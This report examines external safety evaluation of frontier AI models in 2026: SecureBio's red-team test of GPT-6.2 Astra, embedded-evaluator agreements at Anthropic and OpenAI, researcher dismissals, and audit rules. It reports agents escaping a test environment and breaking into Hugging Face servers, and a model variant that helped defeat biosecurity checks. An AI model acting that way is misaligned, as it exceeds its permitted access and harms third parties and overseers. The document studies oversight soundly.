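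A subtler problem is that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry what she learns at one to the next. Reading rooms and encryption do little to prevent this. Charnock and colleagues still thought the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak support for the deeper levels of access, since most of the assessments companies had volunteered for involved only shallow access.

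### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public release. SecureBio received several variants of the model with different safeguards. One had its biological filters switched off but kept its trained refusals. A "railfree" variant had neither the filters nor the refusals. Others had the full safeguards that customers would get. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance, and SecureBio chose its own methods.

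SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated release candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later, and SecureBio published a summary on 2 December. The assessment took 15 weekdays, while Charnock and colleagues put the longest evaluations at more than 20.

SecureBio found mixed changes in the new model's abilities and no large improvement. The model was slightly better than GPT-6 Astra at virology and modestly better on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. The railfree variant was also good at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and in some cases its version outperformed the original.

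SecureBio thought its most consequential finding was a drop in refusals. In one test, it asks a model for help defeating a biosecurity check. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request when tested before release, even with the filters off. The first GPT-6.2 variant refused 2.1% of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then helped, which reduces the immediate risk, but SecureBio pointed out that the advice could still be useful with the dangerous material.

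| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Biological filters | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Removed | Off | 0% |
| First variant without filters | Present | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant without filters | Present | Off | 100% |
| Three production configurations | Present | On | 100% |

Testers could not see the weakness in the production version, because the filters blocked every request in the test whether or not the model would have refused it. They could not see it in the railfree variant either, because OpenAI had deliberately removed that variant's refusals. To find it, a tester had to switch off the filters but leave the model's refusals in place.

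OpenAI's customers would have been safe from this weakness as long as the filters never failed. As a hypothetical example, suppose the filters miss 1% of 1,000 dangerous requests, so that ten reach the model. A model that refuses every dangerous request would answer none of the ten, while one that refuses only 2.1% would answer nearly all of them.

After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated variant, which refused every request in the test with its filters off. The repair was quick and creditable, and is probably the clearest public example of an outside biosecurity test changing a model before release. But the evidence that it worked comes from the same test that exposed the problem. A model can learn to refuse one kind of request and still help with a closely related one, and SecureBio had only a week with the updated candidates.

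The episode also depended on OpenAI, which chose to lend SecureBio the variant with only its filters off and to let SecureBio publish what it found. SecureBio could report its findings without printing any dangerous requests because the percentages were enough to show them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a nearly finished model, as SecureBio did, cannot catch problems that arise earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident, and that evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo was preparing to offer that service, so it had an interest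 in the conclusion. The argument is somewhat weaker for weapons knowledge, because the main worry is the version the public will get. But a company's staff may use a new model for months before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

In October, Anthropic began an arrangement to give a team from METR "employee-like access", which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would instead see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions.

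Anthropic gave METR's six staff equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that they publish their own results and that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The same story quoted Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief and the leader of the 2019 study of GPT-2's release, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which knows more about biological weapons than METR does, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

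The first big test of Anthropic's power to redact was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and did not concern weapons. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

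A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied on the company's behalf that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

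In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI may redact confidential information and may ask an assessor to delay publication. The detailed terms differ.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns by talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

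Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the limits of a six-week project to review the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access. Transluce can use at least one internal OpenAI model, but it may not publish results about such models. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space, but does not otherwise pay Transluce. Transluce will publicly disclose which requests OpenAI refused and give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

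| Evaluator | Subject | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can seek redactions and must confirm some employee statements |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can seek redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
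| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in a large training run, and the monitoring of models | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Goodfire publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen good evaluators without being forced to, but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce itself wrote that it did not have comparable access. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's project looked much like contract work.

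OpenAI's four assessors will study how models behave during training and internal use, and none of them has a project on weapons knowledge. Their terms still matter for evaluations of weapons knowledge, because a biosecurity evaluator will need to withhold more than they do. Readers cannot tell from a redacted page whether a company is keeping a method from terrorists or a training technique from a competitor. The evaluator's right to state the reason for a redaction therefore matters more in biology than the right to publish every detail. That right only lets readers know how much they are taking on trust, and they still cannot check the hidden evidence.

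### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported by 2 October that some of the information might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

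The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and on 9 October the company defended itself publicly. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but gave no further details.

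Korbak said he had been told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

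Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may talk to an evaluator as part of the job and still share something the rules forbid, and a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge whether the punishment was fair. Nothing in either account suggests that the information concerned weapons.

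The effect on evaluators does not depend on who was right. An employee who knows that a filter has a gap but is unsure what she may tell a visiting assessor has a strong reason to say nothing. Apollo's rule about employee statements, which OpenAI agreed to the following month, at least gives her a procedure, but it also gives OpenAI a say over which of her statements Apollo can publish. The safe harbour that researchers demanded in 2024 would not have helped her, because it would have covered only outsiders with accounts.

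### What the rules say about evaluators

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and the European Union has gone furthest in writing down what a company should provide. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods, and that the Code does not explain what these terms require. They matched their three levels of access to the three phrases. Under that matching, a company would meet best practice by letting evaluators question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about it. This is their own reading, and regulators may expect more.

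The Code is more definite on two points. It asks signatories to give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards for monitoring after release, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. It also commits signatories not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results, if the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and the responsible disclosure of flaws. This is part of what Longpre and colleagues had wanted, but it mainly covers evaluators a company has already given access.

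In the United States, Congress has debated several bills. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal from June that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

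In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent. The coalition welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency but observed that the companies decide how far those promises go. It also wanted Congress to let states add stricter rules.

Three later proposals come closer to that position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a draft of the SAFE AI Act with the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalize what the Trump administration already does. The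 FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports third-party reviews of this kind.

The White House has moved faster than Congress. In September AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hiring an auditor does not determine what the auditor may test. On SecureBio's test, an audit of only the production version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have found that it refused every request, although the underlying model refused about one in fifty.
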